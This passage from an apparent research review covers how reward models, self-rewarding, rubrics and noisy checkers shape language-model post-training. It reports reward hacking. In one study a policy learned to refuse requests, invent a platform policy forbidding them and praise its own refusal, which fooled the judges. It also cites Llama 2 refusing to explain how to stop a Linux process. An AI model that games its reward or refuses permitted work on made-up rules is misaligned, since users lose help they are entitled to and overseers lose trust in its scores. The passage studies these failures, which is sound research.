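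When mathematics problems have known answers, a policy's accuracy can be measured without a gold model. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B for three rounds using a reward model that scores each step of a solution. In every round, the much larger DeepSeek-V3 labelled about 7,500 of the policy's new solutions, and the researchers updated the reward model with these labels. The policy's average accuracy on four tests rose from 56.7% to 62.7% after the first round, 64.0% after the second and 65.8% after the third.

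They did not run the same three rounds with a frozen reward model, but they compared old and new reward models at picking the best of 64 solutions from the latest policy. The updated one did better in every round, by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 percentage points. Updating the reward model helped, but the direct benefit was small compared with the policy's nine-point gain. Some of the policy's later improvement may have come from more training alone.

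### Updating the reward model without fresh labels

New labels cost money, so several recent methods update the reward model on the policy's responses without having them labelled. By the data-processing inequality, such an update can't reveal a preference that neither model has learned, though it may make better use of what they have learned.

Mutual-Taught, the method Shi, Huang and colleagues compared with their frozen baseline, first trains the policy with a round of DPO. It then pairs each new response with the old policy's response to the same prompt and labels the new one as better. It trains the reward model on these pairs, except those in which the old reward model strongly favours the old response. The labels are right only if the policy has improved, and it may not have if it overoptimised the old reward model.

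Mutual-Taught's policy had a length-corrected win rate of 38.4% on AlpacaEval 2 after one round, and 54.1% after a second round with the updated reward model. Two rounds with the frozen reward model gave 43.4%. The updated reward model can't account for all of that difference, because Mutual-Taught was already almost five points ahead after the first round, when both methods used the original reward model. Their training settings differed, and Mutual-Taught also selected the best checkpoint from each round.

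In a more convincing test, Shi, Huang and colleagues trained a different policy, a Mistral model with seven billion parameters, for one round against each version of the reward model. The win rate was 42.0% with the original version and 46.8% with the final one, so the improvement was not specific to the policy that had produced the data. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, the average score rose from 84.7 to 87.0. Nearly all of that gain came from reasoning questions, where the score rose from 86.4 to 95.7. The scores for ordinary chat, difficult chat and safety changed by no more than about a point. The researchers suggest that the policy that produced the data was already strong at reasoning, so its before-and-after pairs were more reliable there.

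In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train the reward model on its own scores during reinforcement learning. An added component predicts the average score for each prompt. Responses that score clearly above the prediction are used as good examples, and those clearly below it as bad ones. The reward model's average accuracy on six tests rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 51.7% to 54.2%. Such modest gains are not surprising, because this training makes a reward model more confident in its judgements, including the wrong ones.

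*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can also do harm, using a summarisation task. The researchers tested two ways of updating a reward model after every policy update, both using the responses it had scored highest and lowest. The simpler method adjusted only the final layer, which outputs the score. The other also gave the reward model the policy's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a response.

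| Reward model | Llama 3 8B, length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Pythia 2.8B, win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Final layer updated | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Updated with the policy's activations | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The simple update improved performance slightly in dialogue but reduced it by more than eight points on summaries. Adding the policy's activations helped on both tasks and, in the Llama experiment, raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 72.3% to 78.6%. Replacing the activations with random noise removed the benefit, which suggests that the policy contained usable information about quality that the reward model lacked. Huang and colleagues did not compare either version with a reward model that received fresh human labels between updates.

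*Cooper* (2025) also updates both models in each training step, but gives the reward model a reference answer to compare with each response. A correct reference answer is outside information, so the limit on self-labelling does not apply there.

### When the policy labels its own responses

Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. They first trained a model both to follow instructions and to judge responses. In each round, the model wrote several responses to each prompt and scored each out of five. DPO then trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Because the same model writes and judges the responses, each round also changes the judge and may improve it.

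Whether self-labelling helps depends on what the model already knows, as a stripped-down version makes clear. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a policy that uses the log-probability of a response as its reward. Substituting $r=\log\pi_t$ into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{\log\pi_t(y)/\beta}=\pi_t(y)^{1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, each exact round squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the most common response soon gets nearly all the probability, as the most common move did when the chess models played at a low temperature. In the toy case, that response is A, which is wrong, so one round lowers the mean true reward from 1.80 to 1.58, and further rounds take it towards 1.

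A policy trained with DPO can also score its own responses. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, start with a policy $\pi_1$ trained with DPO from $\pi_0$. They score new responses by $\beta\log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$, the reward implied by that first round, and use the best and worst of 16 responses for another round. If this round reaches the exact optimum for that reward, it gives $\pi_2\propto\pi_1\cdot(\pi_1/\pi_0)$. The new implied reward, $\beta\log(\pi_2/\pi_1)$, then equals the old one apart from a constant for each prompt. In this ideal case, the procedure is therefore equivalent to repeated rounds with a frozen reward model.

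Any bias in the implied reward then builds up. Without a correction, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length, which cut the difference to 21 characters. For Zephyr, a policy based on Mistral 7B, this raised the length-corrected win rate after one round from 13.3% to 18.9%. They also mixed in pairs from the original preference data, and results were best when these pairs made up half of the training set.

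Their implied reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 response pairs. A separate reward model trained on the same data agreed on 62.4%, and one trained on about nine times as many comparisons agreed on 65.6%. In the GPT-2 experiments by Shi, Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, a separate reward model learned preferences better than DPO did. The new test used only the policy's own responses, and Chen and colleagues note that separate reward models with abundant data do better over a wider range of tasks.

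*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. Shi, Huang and colleagues ran three rounds of Meta-Rewarding, a variant in which the model also judges its own judgements to improve them. The table gives length-corrected win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.

| Study and starting model | Labeller | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
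|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B after SFT | Policy as judge | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| Shi, Huang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Policy as judge (Meta-Rewarding) | 23.1 | 34.2 | 36.4 | 37.5 | – |
| Shi, Huang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Frozen reward model | 23.1 | 33.6 | 43.4 | 47.2 | – |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama 3 8B after DPO | Policy as judge | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | – | – |
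| Chen and colleagues, Llama 3 8B after DPO | Implied reward | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues, Zephyr 7B | Policy as judge | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues, Zephyr 7B | Implied reward | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | – | – |

Win rates from different studies are not comparable, since the judges and starting models differ. In most rows, the first round brought the largest gain and later rounds added much less. Shi, Huang and colleagues found that a separate reward model gave about the same first-round gain as self-judging but much larger gains afterwards, even though that model was frozen. Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds and describe this as an open problem. On two other tests of dialogue, the self-rewarding policy of Wang, Wang and colleagues peaked in the third round and then declined slightly.

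These tests all use a language model as the judge, and the gains were far smaller on questions with known answers. Over four rounds of self-rewarding, the same policy's accuracy rose only from 53.0% to 55.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 53.1% to 53.8% on ARC, a set of science questions. Self-rewarding probably taught the policy, in large part, how to present an answer.

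Wang, Wang and colleagues trace the slowdown to the preference pairs. As the policy improved, its worst responses improved along with its best, and the gap between their GPT-4o-mini scores shrank ninefold. The size of a DPO update depends on the difference between the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses. The researchers prove that this difference vanishes as the model's internal representations of the two responses converge. *DRIFT* (2025) describes the same problem and avoids it by using responses that real users were dissatisfied with as the rejected ones, which also brings in judgements from outside the model.

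A policy would also change little if it had already learned all it could from its judge. To test whether the pairs were the cause instead, Wang, Wang and colleagues kept the policy as its own judge but took the rejected response from the original SFT model whenever that model's worst response scored lower. After four rounds, the length-corrected win rate was 25.7%, compared with 19.9% without this change, so the policy could still learn from its judge. The full method, which also takes chosen responses from a temporary, further-trained copy of the policy, reached 27.9%. Its advantage over ordinary self-rewarding was smaller for a 70-billion-parameter policy, at 38.7% against 35.6%. A three-billion-parameter policy hardly improved on this measure with either method.

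The quality of the judge also mattered. When the researchers replaced self-judging with AutoJ, a separate model trained to evaluate responses, the 6-billion-parameter version gave roughly the same results as self-judging. The 13-billion-parameter version gave clearly better results, both for ordinary self-rewarding and for the researchers' own method.

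## Experiments that change the reward model

A stronger judge improved self-labelling, and larger reward models raised the quality ceiling in simulations. A developer whose policy has stopped improving might therefore look for a better reward model. But it is hard to tell which one is better, because the usual test, accuracy on held-out comparisons, is only a rough guide to a reward model's effect in training.

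Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, called this problem "objective mismatch". They borrowed the term from a branch of reinforcement learning in which a system learns to predict its environment and then plans with those predictions. Better predictions do not always lead to better plans. With language models, developers fit the reward model to comparisons, train the policy to raise the reward model's score, and then evaluate the policy on benchmarks or with users. Progress at one step need not carry over to the next. The paper argued a position without reporting experiments, and its title does not refer to a measured ceiling. Its examples were faults in released models, such as a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to kill (stop) a Linux process. Researchers have since tested the links between the steps.

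### Benchmark scores and results in training

In an early test, *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024), more accurate reward models generally produced better policies. The researchers ran PPO against four reward models with about seven billion parameters each. The reward models' accuracy on a cleaned set of human comparisons ranged from 46%, slightly worse than guessing, to 78%. The policies' average reward scores on the same kind of prompts rose with accuracy, from −8.5 to −7.5. The pattern was less consistent on prompts about helpfulness alone, where a reward model with 71% accuracy produced a better policy than one with 80%.

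In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. About 70% of them are previously unused questions from real users. In most areas the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best reward model scored 84.1%.

The first experiment used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling. An eight-billion-parameter policy, the SFT version of Tülu 3, generated 16 responses to each question from seven standard tests, and each reward model selected one. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average test result was 0.87. Reward models with higher benchmark scores were therefore usually better at choosing from a fixed set of responses.

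Malik and colleagues got different results with PPO. They trained the same policy against 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. The policy started at 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the preference data used for their reward models had reached 60.3. The weakest reward models brought smaller gains, but all those that suited the policy and scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark brought it to about the same level as DPO. Within that range, a higher benchmark score made little difference, although the best PPO policy did better than the DPO version.

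The plateau may have arisen because the reward models and the DPO policy had learned from much the same comparisons. The policy may also have been too small to do much better on tests of knowledge and mathematics, whatever the reward. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint for each reward model, which hides most of the damage from overoptimisation. A more robust reward model might have done better than the others in longer runs without this selection. The plateau is good evidence that benchmark scores stop predicting PPO results above a modest level, but much weaker evidence that no reward model could have improved the policy further.

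Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy did not match. In one kind of mismatch, the reward model came from Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct and the policy from Tülu 3, although both descend from the same base model. In the other, the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own policy's model family instead of downloading the reward model itself.

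### How an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks responses. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps. For a policy $\pi$ and a prompt, the reward variance is

$$V=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\,r(y')\big)^2\Big]$$

which is small when the responses that the policy is likely to give have similar scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues, in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time $t$ needed to raise the mean reward by a fixed amount satisfies

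$$t\ge c\,V^{-1/3}$$

Here $V$ is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. The constant $c$ depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the response length and the network. The bound applies to policy gradient methods, such as PPO, and covers gains in both the true reward and the proxy. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer.

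The proof starts from the gradient, which determines how training changes the policy. Each response contributes to the gradient in proportion to how far its score lies above or below the average, so low variance in the scores means a small gradient. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient does not grow quickly once training begins to move the policy. The policy therefore starts on a wide plateau and takes a long time to leave it.

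Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow. An example is a reward model that keeps the order of the true rewards but shrinks the gaps between all the likely responses. Training can be much faster with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if it scores one good response $y$ far above everything else. The training time is then at most proportional to $1/\pi_0(y)$. Razin and colleagues proved this for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, trained with exact gradients instead of estimates from samples.

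They then tested the idea on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, using a high-quality reward model as the true reward. They trained proxy reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and from other models, and put all the scores on the same scale.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
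| Proxy trained on the policy's responses only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy trained on an equal mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy trained on other models' responses only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The policy learned much more slowly from the true reward with smaller gaps than from the less accurate proxies. The unmodified true reward also had fairly low variance, which probably explains why the policy could improve faster with a proxy early in training. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward functions, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative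 correlation with accuracy may not hold in general.

A second experiment used four public reward models with up to eight billion parameters and several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. No single reward model was best for every policy. The least accurate one had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training against it increased its own score the most, but this did not lead to a higher true reward. This suggests that variance speeds up learning, while accuracy determines whether that learning improves the true reward. Differences in variance may also explain part of the mismatch in the RewardBench 2 experiments, though that is a guess.

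### When all the likely responses score alike

A policy near its score ceiling mostly gives responses that its reward model scores highly, so its reward variance should be low and further training should be slow. In the toy case with three answers, the variance of the proxy reward falls from 0.61 before training to 0.06 at a β of 0.3, which by the formula roughly doubles the minimum time for a given further gain. The slowdown near the ceiling is an inference, because Razin and colleagues tested policies at the start of reinforcement learning, not policies already near the ceiling.

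Whether a new reward model would help depends on why the scores are alike. The toy policy gives the same answer 95% of the time, so its variance under the true reward is only 0.05. Changing the reward model would move such a policy in the right direction, but slowly, and the policy also needs different responses. If a policy's responses still vary in quality but its reward model scores them alike, a reward model that distinguishes them would restore the signal. A developer could check which case applies by having people, or a second reward model, rank several of the policy's responses to the same prompt.

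Low variance matters less for DPO, which uses the order of the scores and ignores the gaps between them. The reward model's labels remain useful if it still ranks responses with close scores correctly, but its ranking is least reliable for those responses.

The closest test on language models used a checker instead of a reward model. Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted nearly correct arithmetic answers. By about step 50, almost every response earned the full reward, and training stalled.

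Yu and Lu (2026) ran a more direct test on image models in *CAST*. They collected 307,772 images from four strong open models and scored them with PickScore, a reward model trained on human preferences. Each model's average was close to 0.9, and the standard deviation was less than 5% of the average. They compared PickScore with GenEval 2, a benchmark that uses a vision model to check separate facts, such as whether a picture contains three pink cows. The standard deviation on GenEval 2 was 18 to 23% of the average. Yu and Lu then trained two of the models by reinforcement learning with either a preference reward or the GenEval 2 checks. Their method, CAST, uses the same checks but gives separate feedback on each fact and on the part of the image that shows it.

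| Training | FLUX.2: GenEval 2 | FLUX.2: overall quality | Qwen-Image: GenEval 2 | Qwen-Image: overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 52.8 | 78.0 | 50.7 |
| Preference reward | 81.9 | 53.3 | 77.9 | 50.1 |
| Checks added into one score | 84.5 | 52.7 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| CAST | 86.0 | 53.4 | 80.8 | 51.3 |

The preference reward brought no consistent gain, and replacing it with the checks raised the GenEval 2 score on both models. But the same vision model supplied the training reward and graded this benchmark, so a higher score is partly a higher proxy reward. On Qwen-Image-Bench, the separate test of overall quality, replacing the preference reward with the added-up checks lowered FLUX.2's score by 0.6 points and raised Qwen-Image's by 0.6, leaving both close to their scores before training. Only CAST raised both models above those earlier scores, by about 0.6 points.

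It is also unclear whether the preference reward failed because its scores were so close together. PickScore and GenEval 2 ranked pairs of images in the same order only 53 to 57% of the time. A preference reward with well-spread scores might have done no better on GenEval 2, because it would still have measured something different.

### Stronger judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few experiments in which policies clearly reached their score ceiling. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was the gold judge and scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, then trained three policies of four to eight billion parameters against those judges.

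When the judges gave a score directly, most policies eventually received the maximum of 9 while their gold scores fell. A larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, as in earlier simulations, but did not prevent it. When the judges wrote out their reasoning first, the policies again came close to the maximum, but their gold scores also rose, with a steep increase after 700 to 1,000 steps.

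The researchers then inspected 100 responses from one policy and found that it had learned the same trick in all of them. It refused the request, claimed that the request broke a platform policy, made up a policy forbidding exactly that request, and added a note praising the refusal. The trick still worked after they rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. On the creative writing part of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, a better result than Gemini 2.5 achieved. An independent judge can therefore share the weaknesses of the one used in training, and the researchers found the problem only by reading the responses.

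Agreement with the gold judge on fixed responses did not predict these results. The four-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, and a direct judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8, yet the policies trained with the reasoning judge got far higher gold scores. These reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, and reasoning judges trained without it led to ordinary overoptimisation.

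In Raychev and colleagues' simulation, where the gold judge gave direct verdicts, direct judges had done better. In both experiments, the proxies that worked the same way as the gold judge performed better. This may mean that resemblance to the gold judge matters more than reasoning, and that part of the apparent gain comes from errors the proxies share with the gold judge.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall score with a list of things that a good answer to a particular prompt should or should not contain. A language model decides whether each criterion holds. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes how the verdicts become a reward. Criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, which is negative for faults, and $g_k$ is 1 if the criterion holds and 0 otherwise:

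$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for stating the dose and −2 for recommending a needless test. An answer that names the drug, omits the dose and recommends no test gets $(5+2)/10=0.7$. The maximum reward is 1, so a policy whose answers to a prompt all satisfy the rubric can learn nothing more from that prompt.

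*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) combines pairwise comparisons with a curriculum and trains without human preference data or a stronger teacher model. People preferred the trained policy's creative writing to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, the policy improved on the starting model by 14.6% and did better than one trained with a separate rubric for each prompt. The human comparison is stronger evidence than the benchmark score because a policy can easily fool automatic judges. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubric methods, also describes an experiment in which combining checkable rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

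Rubrics can fail because the judge misreads the response or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. A better judge corrects only the first problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on medical questions that shows both failures. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge, but judges who saw no rubric still preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

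Adding rubrics to an ordinary judge does not reliably prevent overoptimisation either. Liu, Yu and colleagues gave their 14-billion-parameter direct judge rubrics written by the gold judge. The direct judge's agreement with the gold judge rose from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policies trained with it still overoptimised.

### How wrong a checker can be

Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 or 0. It accepts a fraction $f_+$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $f_-$ of correct ones. Correct answers then earn $1-f_-$ on average and wrong ones earn $f_+$, so the difference is

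$$J=1-f_--f_+$$

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse what this means for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that compares each response's reward with the average for several responses to the same prompt. It divides the difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$. If the policy gives a wrong answer with probability $p$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then in their idealised model

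$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

When $J$ is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, however noisy the checker is. When $J$ is zero, the model learns nothing, and when $J$ is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Rad and colleagues saw the same reversal when they trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs.

The formula also shows that progress slows as wrong answers become rare. If the checker makes each kind of error 10% of the time, $p$ falls about 19 times more slowly when 5% of answers are wrong than when 50% are. Late in training, $p$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ if the checker sometimes rejects correct answers, and in proportion to $1/t^2$ if it never does. Cutting the share of wrong answers tenfold then takes ten times as much training in the first case and about three times as much in the second.

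Real training runs stop long before the limit, so noise lowers their accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies trained at a $J$ of 0.3 in the Python experiments finished at about 15 or 16% accuracy, compared with 20.8% under a clean checker. At the same $J$, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting correct ones.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also used Python problems, with Qwen3 8B as the policy. They reversed every test result for some groups of responses. With 20% of groups reversed, the average reward stayed within one point of the 89.0% reached without reversals. It fell by 2.0 points at 30% and by much more at 40%, where $J$ is 0.2. The estimates are rough, and at 20% the data are compatible with a loss of up to 2.9 points. Reversing individual test results did more harm than reversing whole groups at the same rate.

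These errors were unusually mild because the researchers drew them afresh every time a prompt came up, so the errors could cancel out over repeated passes. A reward model makes the same mistake each time. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that predicted their results, the policy rose from 48.7% to 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter checker, but only to 70.4% with a four-billion-parameter one. The smaller checker still helped a great deal, but it left the policy far below the 90.0% achieved with correct tests. Each of the two checker results comes from a single run.

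Mistakes in the answer key persist in the same way. Some studies reported that training on entirely wrong answers worked nearly as well as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that the supposedly wrong data contained some correct answers. After they rechecked the data, training on wrong answers left the policy 8 to 10% worse on mathematics than training on correct ones. In a database task, real mistakes by human annotators made the policy 5 to 12% worse.

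Results on mathematics need extra caution when the policy is a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. The Qwen model may have seen the test questions in pretraining, although researchers still dispute the cause. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so some of the reported tolerance for bad checkers may not apply to other models.

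The survey gives a rough accuracy threshold for language models acting as judges. Judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it was at the start, and judges with 92% or more improved it. Accuracy alone can't predict whether a judge will improve a policy, because errors that the policy learns to trigger do far more damage than scattered ones.

A developer who knows a checker's error rates can recover some of the performance lost to those errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections to the training update, one of which needs only the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. The corrections failed on wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers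 supplied the true error rates.

A checker's error rates can also change as the policy improves. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model checked answers without a reference solution. It caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. If it accepted 90% of correct answers from both groups, $J$ would drop from 0.58 to 0.07. These figures come from fixed sets of answers, not from training. If the same thing happens during training, a checker that was accurate enough to bring a policy close to its ceiling may be too inaccurate to improve it further.

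## Experiments that change the responses being compared

A developer can keep the same reward model but change which responses it compares. Responses are on-policy if they come from the policy being trained, and off-policy if they come from other models or from people. Changing only the responses, while keeping the same reward model and prompts, is the most direct test of whether different preference data can improve a policy near its ceiling.

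### What new pairs can teach under the same labeller

DPO learns only from the responses in its pairs. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a rule for a single training step. Let $P(y)$ be the chance that the labels favour response $y$ over its opponents in the data, and $P_\pi(y)$ the chance that the policy's own implied rewards predict. To a first approximation,

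$$\Delta\log\pi(y)\;\propto\;P(y)-P_\pi(y)$$

The step makes $y$ more likely if the policy underrates it and less likely if the policy overrates it. A response that appears in no pair keeps its probability.

The proof does not account for the parameters that real networks share between similar responses. When Kim and colleagues trained a language model on a single pair, the probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed, but a response similar to the chosen one also became more likely. With many pairs, these side effects can combine to make a chosen response less likely, and this happened to many of them.

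The reward model can score a response that has not appeared in the training pairs. Adding that response to a pair lets the policy learn from the score, which can move the policy closer to the score ceiling without changing the ceiling. Whether the answers improve depends on how accurately the reward model scores the new responses.

Both outcomes can occur in the toy case, where the reward model wrongly ranks the padded answer C above the brief answer B. The table gives the DPO solution for β = 0.5, assuming that any answer not in the pairs keeps its starting probability.

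| Pairs in the data | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against C only | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 1.92 | 1.58 |
| A against B only | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 2.05 | 2.51 |
| All three kinds | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 2.76 | 2.13 |

Adding the missing pairs raises the proxy reward of both policies. The first policy's true reward also rises, because the reward model correctly scores A lowest, but the second policy's true reward falls. The second policy had beaten the earlier quality ceiling of 2.14 only because its data left out C, which the reward model overrates, and a developer seldom knows which responses to leave out.

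### Starting from a policy that has only imitated

Most controlled studies start from an SFT model, which has plenty of room to improve. In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues varied how often a policy drew new responses during training. In one task, the reward was highest for very short responses, which the starting policy rarely gave, and sampling more often led to faster learning and a higher true reward. In another, the reward was highest for responses of average length, which the policy already gave often, and sampling more often made little difference. A policy near its score ceiling is more like the one in the second task, so it may gain less from new samples.

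Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the quality of the responses. Their policy was the eight-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3, and a Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters ranked five responses to each prompt from best to worst. They used 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection with responses from many models, and repeated the main tests on 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2. These are some of the UltraFeedback results, averaged over three runs:

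| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | IFEval (following instructions) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 76.5 | 56.1 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 77.0 | 61.3 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 76.0 | 58.7 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 77.4 | 62.2 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. With the best chosen response held fixed, changing the rejected response shifted the result by at most 2.9 points. In a separate test, widening the score gap between chosen and rejected responses without changing the chosen ones added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

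Much of this gain came from the text of the chosen responses. Imitating only the best responses reached 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and DPO that paired those same responses with rejected ones from the current policy reached 37.6. The labeller had mainly picked good text to copy, which would be of little use to a policy that already writes better responses than those in the data.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses set a ceiling on what DPO can achieve, but their own formula allows more. If the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the DPO solution is

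$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When the rejected responses come from the starting policy and β is 1, the trained policy is exactly $\pi_w$, so it is only as good as the chosen responses. Developers often use a β of 0.1 or less, which raises the ratio to at least the tenth power. Suppose that in the toy case the chosen answers are A, B and C with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, for a mean true reward of 1.95. At a β of 0.1, the trained policy gives A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.02, 0.42 and 0.56, and its mean true reward is 2.41.

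Whether a collection's responses are worth copying depends on the policy. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) trained the same Tülu model to imitate the usual chosen responses in UltraFeedback, which lowered its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.1% to 9.8%. Pan and colleagues had probably avoided this drop by adding responses from Mistral models and choosing the best of five with a strong reward model. Matrenok and colleagues also compared four preference methods. Most did best on UltraFeedback with the policy's own responses, but on Magpie-Air, whose responses came from the stronger Llama 3 8B Instruct, most did best with the collection's.

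On-policy responses can also help in small amounts. When Pan and colleagues made them 10% of the data, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with high-quality chosen responses, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with low-quality ones. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain.

### Starting from a policy with preference training

Few controlled studies start from a policy that has already had preference training. The closest is *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* by Sun, Li and colleagues (2025). They trained policies for two rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, taking the responses in each round from either UltraFeedback or the current policy. PairRM, a public model that compares two responses directly, labelled every pair.

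One policy was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preference data, though not on PairRM's labels. Another was an SFT version of Zephyr 7B. Their initial length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 24.6% and 8.1%, respectively.

| Policy and first-round responses | After round 1 | After round 2 on the collection's responses | After round 2 on its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
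| Llama, from the collection | 27.7 | 27.8 | 40.6 |
| Llama, its own | 34.0 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr, from the collection | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 |
| Zephyr, its own | 13.7 | 22.2 | 19.2 |

The second round is more relevant because by then each policy had trained on PairRM's labels. After a first round on the collection's responses, Llama gained 0.1 points from a second round on the collection's responses and 12.8 from a second round on its own. PairRM labelled the data throughout, so the first round had left much of the possible gain from its labels unrealised. But Sun and colleagues do not report how much best-of-n could still raise the policy's score under PairRM, and a policy that could still gain 12.8 points was probably not near its ceiling.

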